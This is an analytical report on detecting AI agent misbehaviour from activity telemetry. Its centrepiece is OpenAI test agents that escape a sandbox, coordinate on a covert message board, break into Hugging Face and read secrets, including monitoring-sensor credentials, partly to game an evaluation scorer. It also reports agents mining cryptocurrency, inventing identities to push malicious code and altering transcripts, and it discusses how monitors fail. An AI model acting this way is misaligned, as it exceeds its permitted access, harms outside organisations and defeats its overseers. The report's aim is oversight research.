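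In another incident, the agent accidentally saved notes under a reserved filename, HEARTBEAT.md. Any text in that file caused the model to answer messages with a short acknowledgement that the gateway automatically removed. The user received no replies for 13 hours, although every component was working as designed. A count of the model's replies would have looked normal, but a count of messages reaching the user would have dropped to zero.

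Activity metrics could probably have caught some of the other failures as well. For example, an operator could have found the unscheduled job by comparing a list of jobs that should run with a record of those that did. Wu later built a program that makes this comparison automatically. An alarm based only on failed jobs would have missed the problem because the job never started.

The longest silent failure lasted 60 days and affected a backup to an external disk. The operating system was denying access to the disk, and it also blocked some of the tools Wu used to investigate. These tools returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal. In another incident, 67 of the assistant's own checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time, which shows that a passing check is evidence of health only if someone has tested that it can fail.

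A person reading the assistant's output noticed roughly 70% of the failures, typically because a digest seemed shallow or an analysis had not arrived. Software tests found almost none, partly because any problem they caught would never have become a silent incident and so would not have been counted. Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the operational checks in place at the time could have caught them. Those checks would have fully caught none of the 15 and given a partial warning for two. Checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of them from recurring.

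Evidence from one system shows that these failures happen, but not how common they are. Wu, who set aside 30 minutes a week to examine the assistant's output, is probably an unusually attentive user. At a company whose agent writes to thousands of customers, no single person reads everything, and people could notice a much smaller share of the failures. The sample also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed yet, so it may be missing the ones that go unnoticed longest.

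No one independently checked the classification. Wu worked with Claude, which helped build the system, write the incident analyses and draft the paper. The incident reports and software are public.

### More code and less review

Software development has some of the best data for comparing activity with results, because companies record each stage from lines of code to releases. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company that set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

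Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Some of this increase may not have been due to AI. To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools with colleagues' output in the same months. Their main estimate was that adoption raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Two other methods gave smaller effects that were not statistically significant at the 5% level, although the researchers argue that these methods understate gains that build up over time.

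Spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold. Anyone who used tokens to measure work would have overstated its growth more than tenfold.

The company also had more code to review than its people could handle. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, and automated reviews handled much of the additional reviewing.

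| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

This shift matters more for oversight than the growth in output does. The company's chosen metric doubled while the share of changes on which a reviewer commented fell by almost half. Throughout the period, humans approved about 50% of pull requests without commenting, and the record doesn't show whether they read those changes carefully or only glanced at them.

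He et al. conclude only that there was no sudden drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed about the same or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss security incidents, undiscovered defects and code that becomes hard to maintain.

Human review also seems to be declining elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses public code from 224 organisations and finds that human review tends to fall as signs of AI automation increase. The review rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower than for other pull requests, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

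In popular software projects, 61% of pull requests by agents had no recorded review, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026). The share that went unread may be lower, because some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. Agents also wrote 72% of the review comments across all the agents' pull requests, so a dashboard that counts every comment as evidence of human oversight would overstate that oversight.

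Increases in code also lead to much smaller increases in finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier. The table shows their estimates for three generations of tools, from code autocompletion to agents that work independently.

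| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

An operator who charts commits would report a 180% increase in activity, while releases rose 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so extra code is a poor substitute for the human effort needed to review and release it.

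A simplified version shows how strong this bottleneck is. Let X be the code that reaches a stage and H the human effort there, and give them equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25, the stage's output is:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code (X) and human effort (H) both equal 1, output (Y) is also 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output to only 1.21, and no amount of code can raise it above 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. The equal weights are illustrative, but the formula shows how activity can grow enormously at one stage with little effect on the next.

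The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any marketplace. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they leave out software that companies build for their own use.

### When volume becomes a target

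According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. He and colleagues therefore looked for signs that developers at the company with the pull-request goal were inflating the count, and found few. Output rose when each developer adopted AI and changed little when the company announced its goal. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase in output. These checks are good evidence against deliberate inflation, but they don't measure the value of the extra code.

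Token counts are easier to inflate than counts of merged pull requests, because a pull request has to pass some kind of review, even if another program does it, while an agent can use tokens on a task that nobody needs. In 2026, Amazon closed KiroRank, an internal ranking that scored employees by their activity on Kiro, the company's AI development platform. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, citing the Financial Times, describes workers setting agents to pointless tasks to climb the ranking. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly told staff not to use AI just for its own sake and said that the ranking had created extra costs.

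Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees* reports that an Amazon spokesperson confirmed the ranking's closure to Business Insider. The evidence of inflated use comes from employees. 404 Media spoke to several, and some admitted cheating. One said they did so after managers told them they weren't using AI enough. Amazon's official announcement gave a different reason for the closure, saying the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI tools.

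A similar ranking at Meta listed the company's top 250 token users. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that some employees ran agents for hours to raise their counts. The highest-ranked user averaged 281 billion tokens, which would cost about $1.4 million at the $5 per million tokens that Munis uses for comparison. The ranking disappeared two days after the press reported on it. Meta said the employee who built it had taken it down voluntarily, and according to a notice on the page, the reason was that its data had been shared outside the company.

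Pointless tasks also make volume less useful for monitoring. An agent doing unnecessary work looks healthy because it is connected, finishes its jobs and has high throughput. The extra activity also makes real problems harder to find. In the earlier example, the agent's daily tool calls have a standard deviation of 800. If its users add pointless tasks that vary independently with a standard deviation of 2,000 calls, the combined standard deviation is √(800² + 2,000²), or about 2,150. A loop that makes 4,000 extra calls then raises the count by 1.9 standard deviations instead of 5, and the total variation distance falls from 0.99 to 0.65.

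An operator can reduce this problem by keeping monitoring metrics out of performance reviews and rankings, but that won't help if staff suspect that managers will look at the numbers anyway.

### A fleet exposed by a browser update

A website that agents visit has even less information about them than their operator does. It receives their requests but not their instructions or traces, and an agent can claim to be an ordinary browser. Cequence, which sells bot protection, published data on agent traffic in November 2026. The data come from its own customers, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that websites need to analyse behaviour.

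Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* describes a new stream of automated traffic on a telecommunications company's websites. The traffic appeared in September, the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent, and grew within three weeks from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, passed additional identity checks, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts. They all identified themselves as ordinary desktop browsers.

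The company's human customers took about two weeks to adopt a new browser version. In the suspicious traffic, that version's share rose from almost nothing to about 98% in 48 hours, which suggests that one operator was updating a whole fleet of browsers. Aggregate data revealed this pattern by showing each version's share of requests over time, whereas a single request from the new version would have looked normal.

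The update suggested that many visitors shared an operator, but it didn't show who had sent them or whether their actions were acceptable. Cequence's system scored more than 270,000 transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring. An operator who wanted to hide such a fleet could update its browsers gradually.

In another case, attackers using the name of a well-known AI agent tested stolen usernames and passwords on an online marketplace. They made 414,210 visits in one week in October, about one and a half times as many as all the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries. The high volume justified a closer look, but a popular genuine agent can also make many visits. The stronger evidence was that every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error.

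Agent names were unreliable in other traffic too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* reports that 63% of visits claiming to come from Perplexity's agents were looking for secrets such as keys and configuration files. Any bot can use the name, so this doesn't implicate Perplexity, but the visits would still be counted as Perplexity's in a chart of visits by agent name.

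Total volume can also fall while potentially risky activity rises. Among agents that Cequence tracked from May to November, visits in which the agent only read pages fell by 73%. Visits in which it signed in, booked, bought, paid or managed an account rose by 240%, and their share grew from 1.4% to 13%. If these figures cover the same visits, the total fell by roughly two-thirds.

Counting specific actions, such as purchases, is more useful than measuring total volume, but the counts still need context. Normally, 0.2% of agent visits ended in a purchase. During early holiday sales from 5 to 15 November, the figure was 3%, or 15 times as high. The sales would have set off an alarm based on the normal rate.

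## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, signal by signal

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were running in internal evaluations without several of the safeguards that OpenAI's products have, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how often a company's customer-service agent will misbehave. The case is still relevant to monitoring because OpenAI published a technical report that dates the signals its staff received over about eight weeks and describes how the staff responded. Any operator might get some of these signals, such as an outage or a network alert.

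OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is a shorter account of the same events. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. For that investigation, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and the claims in its report, so OpenAI is the only source for the history of the alerts.

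### What the agents did

The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether an agent can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agent could install software packages through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally and many agents shared.

The agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory and reach the internet through it. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems using login credentials already exposed online and weaknesses in the systems themselves. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

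According to METR, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board and had posted over 70,000 messages and files there by the end of 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Signals in May and June

On 12 May, an agent in a training run left the first message, a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents were using the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed disallowed internet access.

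Of all the early signals, this one came closest to showing content, because the team had seen what an agent was doing, not just how busy it was. OpenAI doesn't explain how the team noticed or whom it told. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

Some agents were already testing Hugging Face's defences in May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* describes evidence that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found months later. He concluded that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and had sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers from 13 May. There is no evidence that this led to a breach at the time. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event, but researchers told Reuters that the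 activity went beyond what OpenAI had described.

On 27 June, a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI to port sweeps in its research network, which are attempts to connect to many machines to find out which services respond. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

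The alert worked well for choosing what to examine. A network metric led people to the right evaluation, where they discovered the two most important facts about it. They then judged the conduct tolerable. OpenAI does not explain why, but the task may have made the alert look harmless, because agents in a hacking test can be expected to probe machines. These agents, however, were probing OpenAI's own network and cooperating when they should have been isolated.

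The agents had also obtained administrator access to Artifactory the day before. OpenAI mentions no discovery of this until 5 July.

### The overloaded package service

Late on 4 July, sustained heavy use by agents made Artifactory unavailable. After an alert the next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account, as well as unauthorised repositories and plug-ins that could run commands. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July.

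The agents made enough requests to break a service, which led people to look inside it. But this happened nine days after the agents had gained administrator access and almost eight weeks after their first message. A service overloads when demand exceeds its capacity, whether or not an agent's conduct is acceptable. A legitimate rush of package installations or a faulty program that kept retrying could have caused the same outage. Responders could rule out these explanations only by inspecting the accounts, repositories and configuration.

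Their repairs dealt with the compromised service. The rebuild also erased the message board, although the leaders handling the incident did not yet understand what the communication between agents meant. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

The repair was a success in terms of availability, and OpenAI reports no second outage. Its list of key events includes no alert between 5 and 19 July, when the agents organised and carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

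### What counts could have shown

METR reconstructed the number of messages per hour and found that it peaked on 11 July, the day the attack began. OpenAI had launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, so anyone watching the total would have expected it to rise and might not have seen the peak as a warning. Early on 12 July, many runs ended at the same time and activity fell. METR could not establish why, even with access to about 1,300 transcripts.

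More specific counts might have worked better. The part of Artifactory's storage that contained the main message board had about 20 million files and directories when OpenAI copied it. About 1.2 million were messages or fragments of files that agents had sent each other. According to METR's initial inspection of a sample, fewer than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary package traffic. A program that compared new entries with a list of known packages could probably have detected the misuse without reading any agent's reasoning. But it would have had to read the entries' names, which contained the agents' messages, and someone would have had to think of the check in advance.

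Past results offered another way to choose runs. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part in the message board when they used more reasoning effort. An operator with few reviewers could have started with long runs on tasks that nobody had solved. A long run would not have been suspicious by itself, because OpenAI had given some agents very large token budgets to measure their full abilities. OpenAI identified both patterns after the attack, so they may be less reliable as predictors.

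Final scores would not have revealed the problem. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed to pass, and their attack on Hugging Face did not improve their results.

### Detection at Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intrusion by an autonomous agent system. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system in which language models separate real signals from everyday noise in security telemetry. The system flagged the compromise by connecting several signals, none of which had revealed it alone.

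Hugging Face's detection of the agents is the best evidence in this incident for monitoring from telemetry. Hugging Face could not see the agents' instructions or reasoning, only what they did on its own systems. However, its telemetry was much richer than activity totals, and its later analysis used a log of the attacker's actions, including the commands they ran. Hugging Face has not said how many false alarms its detection system normally raises. Detection also came too late to stop the agents from taking credentials and code, and they kept access to Hugging Face's systems until 13 July, two days after the first breach.

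The company then changed its alerting so that a severe signal would page a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, so slow alerting may have been part of the problem.

To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had language models analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* puts the number of attacker actions at about 17,600, based on the company's later forensic report. The safety filters on commercial models had blocked text containing real attack commands, so the company used an open model on its own machines. METR had similar trouble until OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber filters. A content monitor that relies on a commercial model could therefore stop working during a real attack, when the operator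 most needs it.

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it did not know which model had powered the agents. It published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, after OpenAI had acknowledged its role. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company inferred that the agents were trying to cheat on the evaluation and attacked Hugging Face because it might host the solutions.

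METR read the agents' reasoning and inferred a somewhat different motive. Many agents already knew the expected answer but believed an automated scorer would reject it because of how they had obtained it. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent got its answer. Telemetry was enough to identify an intrusion, but investigators needed the transcripts to find this mistaken belief.

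### The alert on 19 July

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's cybersecurity tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related calls (requests involving accounts and permissions) associated with Artifactory. Responders linked the calls to ExploitGym, but at first nobody saw a connection with Hugging Face.

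Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine that hosted part of OpenAI's research systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors.

On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its intrusion, a detail Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. These matches convinced OpenAI that its agents were probably responsible, and it disclosed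 their involvement the next day.

OpenAI says the alert that led to this discovery came from activity that targeted its own infrastructure and was not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face breach. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the company might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face.

### A failure to escalate

The table compares the signals by type of data and by timing relative to the first breach of a Hugging Face server, early on 11 July.

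| Signal | Kind of data | Timing | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and internet access, late May | Direct observation of an agent | About six weeks before | No recorded escalation to incident leaders |
| Port sweeps, 27 June | Network activity | Two weeks before | Traced the source and let the evaluation continue |
| Outage, 4–5 July | Availability and volume | Five to six days before | Repaired the service; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
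| Hugging Face's announcement, 16 July | Outside report based on security telemetry | Five days after | Asked about the effect on its own data |
| Identity-related calls, 19 July | Use of accounts and permissions | Eight days after | Stopped the evaluation and found the connection |

By 27 June, before the breach, OpenAI staff knew about three signals: the message board, the disallowed internet access and the port sweeps. OpenAI therefore lacked more than better measurement. The people who made decisions on 5 July either did not have all of this information or did not recognise how it fitted together. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and writes in a shorter account published the same day that they "should have".

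For nearly two weeks after the outage, no alert led OpenAI to the renewed message board or to the traffic between its agents and Hugging Face. The reasoning monitor might have caught them, but it was not running on these evaluations.

Stopping the evaluation on 27 June might only have delayed the attack. The agents found new routes to the internet within about a day of the restart, and the research model had learned during training to communicate through improvised channels. To prevent a repeat, OpenAI would probably have had to keep similar evaluations stopped until it understood why the agents were cooperating. Wiedermann-Moeller is more confident and believes catching the probing in May could have prevented the July breach.

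### OpenAI's claim about its reasoning monitor

A reasoning monitor is a content monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before acting. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running at the time. OpenAI reached this finding in retrospect, and METR did not test it.

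An alert could plausibly have come in time. The agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July, 76 hours before the first breach. An alert two full days after they regained access would still have come more than a day before the breach.

Their reasoning was also unusually frank. One agent wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work from its assigned task, and others acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their instructions. Because so many agents were involved, even a weak monitor might have found one. More than 50 joined the main message board within a few hours. If a monitor had only a 5% chance of catching each of the first 50, and its misses were independent, the chance of catching at least one would be:

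1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

A monitor that missed the problem in one transcript could easily miss it in the others, since most of the agents used the same model and would probably have reasoned in similar ways.

OpenAI tested its claim on an incident it already understood. For its retrospective reviews, it adjusted the monitor to detect more of the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack. OpenAI doesn't say how much those adjustments contributed to the system now in use, or how well that system would detect a different kind of misconduct.

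OpenAI also gives no false-positive rate for the claim. At a rate of 1%, 20,000 harmless runs would produce 200 false alarms, and responders would spend 100 hours on them at half an hour each. A low rate may be especially hard to achieve in a hacking evaluation, where ordinary work already involves looking for weaknesses. Küsters similarly objects in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that detecting misconduct in one run is different from operating an alert system across millions of runs.

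METR's experience gives another reason for doubt. The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. The model missed a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between datasets in another. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, complained publicly that the AI analysis often left out key details or was wrong. Kahn (2026) concludes in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* that monitoring a model's reasoning may not be a particularly effective defence.

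The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Reconstructing how hundreds of agents interacted over several days is much harder than noticing that one of them is attacking an outside company. Kahn prefers to combine strict access controls with real-time network monitoring, as companies do to guard against dishonest employees. Access controls might well have stopped these agents. But network monitoring raised an alarm on 27 June, and the evaluation continued anyway.

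A reasoning monitor could also have failed to stop the run. OpenAI claims only that its system would have paged the security team, and the person who received the page could still have let the run continue.

Greenblatt noted that these agents reasoned and communicated in ordinary language, but later models might not. Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, mostly in small and obvious tests, and records that an agent can alter are not independent evidence of what it did.

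### New rules for alerts and pauses

OpenAI has since required reasoning monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its more capable Astra models, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a multi-stage system in which small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. These investigators check the model's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

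OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system identifying concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a likely violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any time of day. If staff cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the new rule, responders to a severe alert need a good reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. It's less clear whether port sweeps would now count as severe, because the 30-minute rule applies to alerts from the reasoning monitor. OpenAI is developing separate levels for security signals, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. It also plans to specify who can stop a run and who can approve resuming it.

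If both periods run to their limits, an hour can pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause. On 11 July, agents were sharing Hugging Face's credentials on the message board 26 minutes after first extracting internal data from one of its servers. A pause an hour after the extraction would have come too late to prevent this, but it could still have interrupted most of what followed. The agents took almost 13 hours to go from running code on one server to broad control of several groups of machines.

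OpenAI is also building tools to stop every run of an evaluation at once and to end runs automatically if nobody answers a page. It still plans to monitor volume and is adding alarms for unusual amounts of network traffic, along with sensors on individual machines and traps that a legitimate run should never touch.

OpenAI estimates that the reasoning monitor uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks. The pause rule also interrupts legitimate work whenever staff cannot dismiss a false alarm within half an hour, so a higher false-positive rate means more interruptions.

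## What first revealed other agent incidents

The agents that attacked Hugging Face overloaded a service and set off network alerts, which gave OpenAI several chances to investigate. Agents in other incidents did harm without breaking anything, and some of the companies running them found out only weeks later.

Published accounts often report which signal first led someone to the agent, and sometimes how long after the act this happened. They almost never include the agent's activity counts, so readers can only infer from what the agent did whether a count would have changed.

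### Request rates and firewall alerts

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that volume may have helped reveal. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, a handful of them successfully. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsors it. The company estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

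In both its report and its public summary, Anthropic describes thousands of requests at the peak, at a rate of several per second. It does not claim thousands per second in either document, though the rate is easy to exaggerate. At three requests a second, 6,000 requests would take 33 minutes. That rate would stand out in an account that one person normally uses for conversation. It might look ordinary in a company account with dozens of agents working in parallel, and it would be very hard to see in the provider's total traffic.

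Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. It doesn't identify the alert, so the phrase could refer to a high request count, a long series of requests with suspicious content, or both. It also doesn't give the campaign's start date, so readers can't calculate the detection delay from the published account.

The attackers had divided the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate, and had told Claude that they worked for security firms. A content monitor that checked one request at a time could have missed most of these tasks. Detecting the attack probably required examining many requests together, either by counting them or by reading them as a group. Anthropic later improved its classifiers for cyber misuse, among other changes, which suggests that it did not consider monitoring volume sufficient.

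Anthropic used volume more clearly during the investigation. It took the speed of the activity as proof that software was doing most of the work. It also concluded that the AI was analysing stolen information, because a large amount of data went into the model and only a small amount of text came out. These figures helped Anthropic interpret an attack it already knew about, but they would make poor alarms, because an agent that searches a large body of code for one bug also works fast, reads a lot and writes little.

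*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on training an AI agent called ROME, identifies the first signal more clearly. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security-policy violations coming from the training servers. Some of the traffic was heading for internal systems, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The first warning came from the firewall rather than from the training curves, which researchers use to follow a model's progress.

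The researchers first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The forbidden traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused it. The agent had mined cryptocurrency on the training hardware and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine, although neither was part of any task.

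A count of firewall violations would have risen sharply that morning. But it would have included only traffic that broke the firewall's rules, so it is closer to a count of refused actions than to a total of tool calls. Mining may also have increased processor load, but training servers are normally busy, so a high load would have seemed normal.

The firewall data also didn't identify the agent as the cause. The researchers needed the agent's action logs for that, and with only totals they might have kept looking for a human intruder. The paper doesn't give the date, the number of affected runs or the delay between the first violation and the first alert.

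### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which the institute tested seven models on a hacking challenge in simulated networks. The institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, all between 25 and 28 July 2026. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

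On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the proposed code change. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Telemetry had shown staff which run to read, although the earliest unsanctioned action could have been up to three days old by then.

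The alert depended on the type of connection. AISI doesn't say how much data the agent transferred, and messages to a software maintainer contain very little. An agent that took the same actions over an ordinary connection might not have triggered an alert. AISI acknowledges that its general monitoring found the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

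The alert led staff to one run. They found the other nine by searching every run with automated transcript scans and expert reading, so AISI can report a rate of 10 in 122, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 4% to 15%.

The incidents were not independent, so the uncertainty is larger than an estimate that assumes independence would suggest. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public.

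The rate also varied by model. AISI's figures imply that Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs, out of its total of 43. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for one of its 35 runs, and the other five models for none of their 44. The 8.2% is a poor guide to everyday use because of this variation and because, in some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits.

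### Intrusions found by reviewing old runs

Anthropic found the break-ins it disclosed on 30 July by reviewing past evaluation runs, not through an alert. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the review began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack. It covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By 24 July, Anthropic had identified six runs in which a model gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, at least 12 weeks before.

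In each case, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment, had left a connection open. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

The six runs probably differed widely in volume. One scanned about 9,000 targets, which should have stood out in a count of the addresses it contacted. In another, a model published one malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry, and the package ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so that it was available. PyPI removed it automatically, but Anthropic learned of the run only from its own review. The other four runs affected a single company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, which an agent can read with very few requests.

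A simple network rule could have caught all six. If an evaluation is supposed to have no internet access, the number of outside connections, apart from any needed to run the model, should be zero, and any other number is a reason to stop and investigate. The rule would also flag harmless runs on machines connected to the internet by mistake, but an operator would want to know about those too. Anthropic says checking all internet access paths beforehand and monitoring the evaluation logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

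OpenAI found an intrusion into an Australian government website in much the same way. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that an agent in an internal test was looking for information on public spending on medicines. It gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and viewed internal file names and aggregate statistics that were not public.

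Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the breach to 18 June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a later timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, puts it at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI identified the breach 54 days later, on 11 August. The company was searching old runs for misaligned activity, meaning actions the people in charge did not intend.

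OpenAI then took almost another month to tell Australia. On 10 September, it emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

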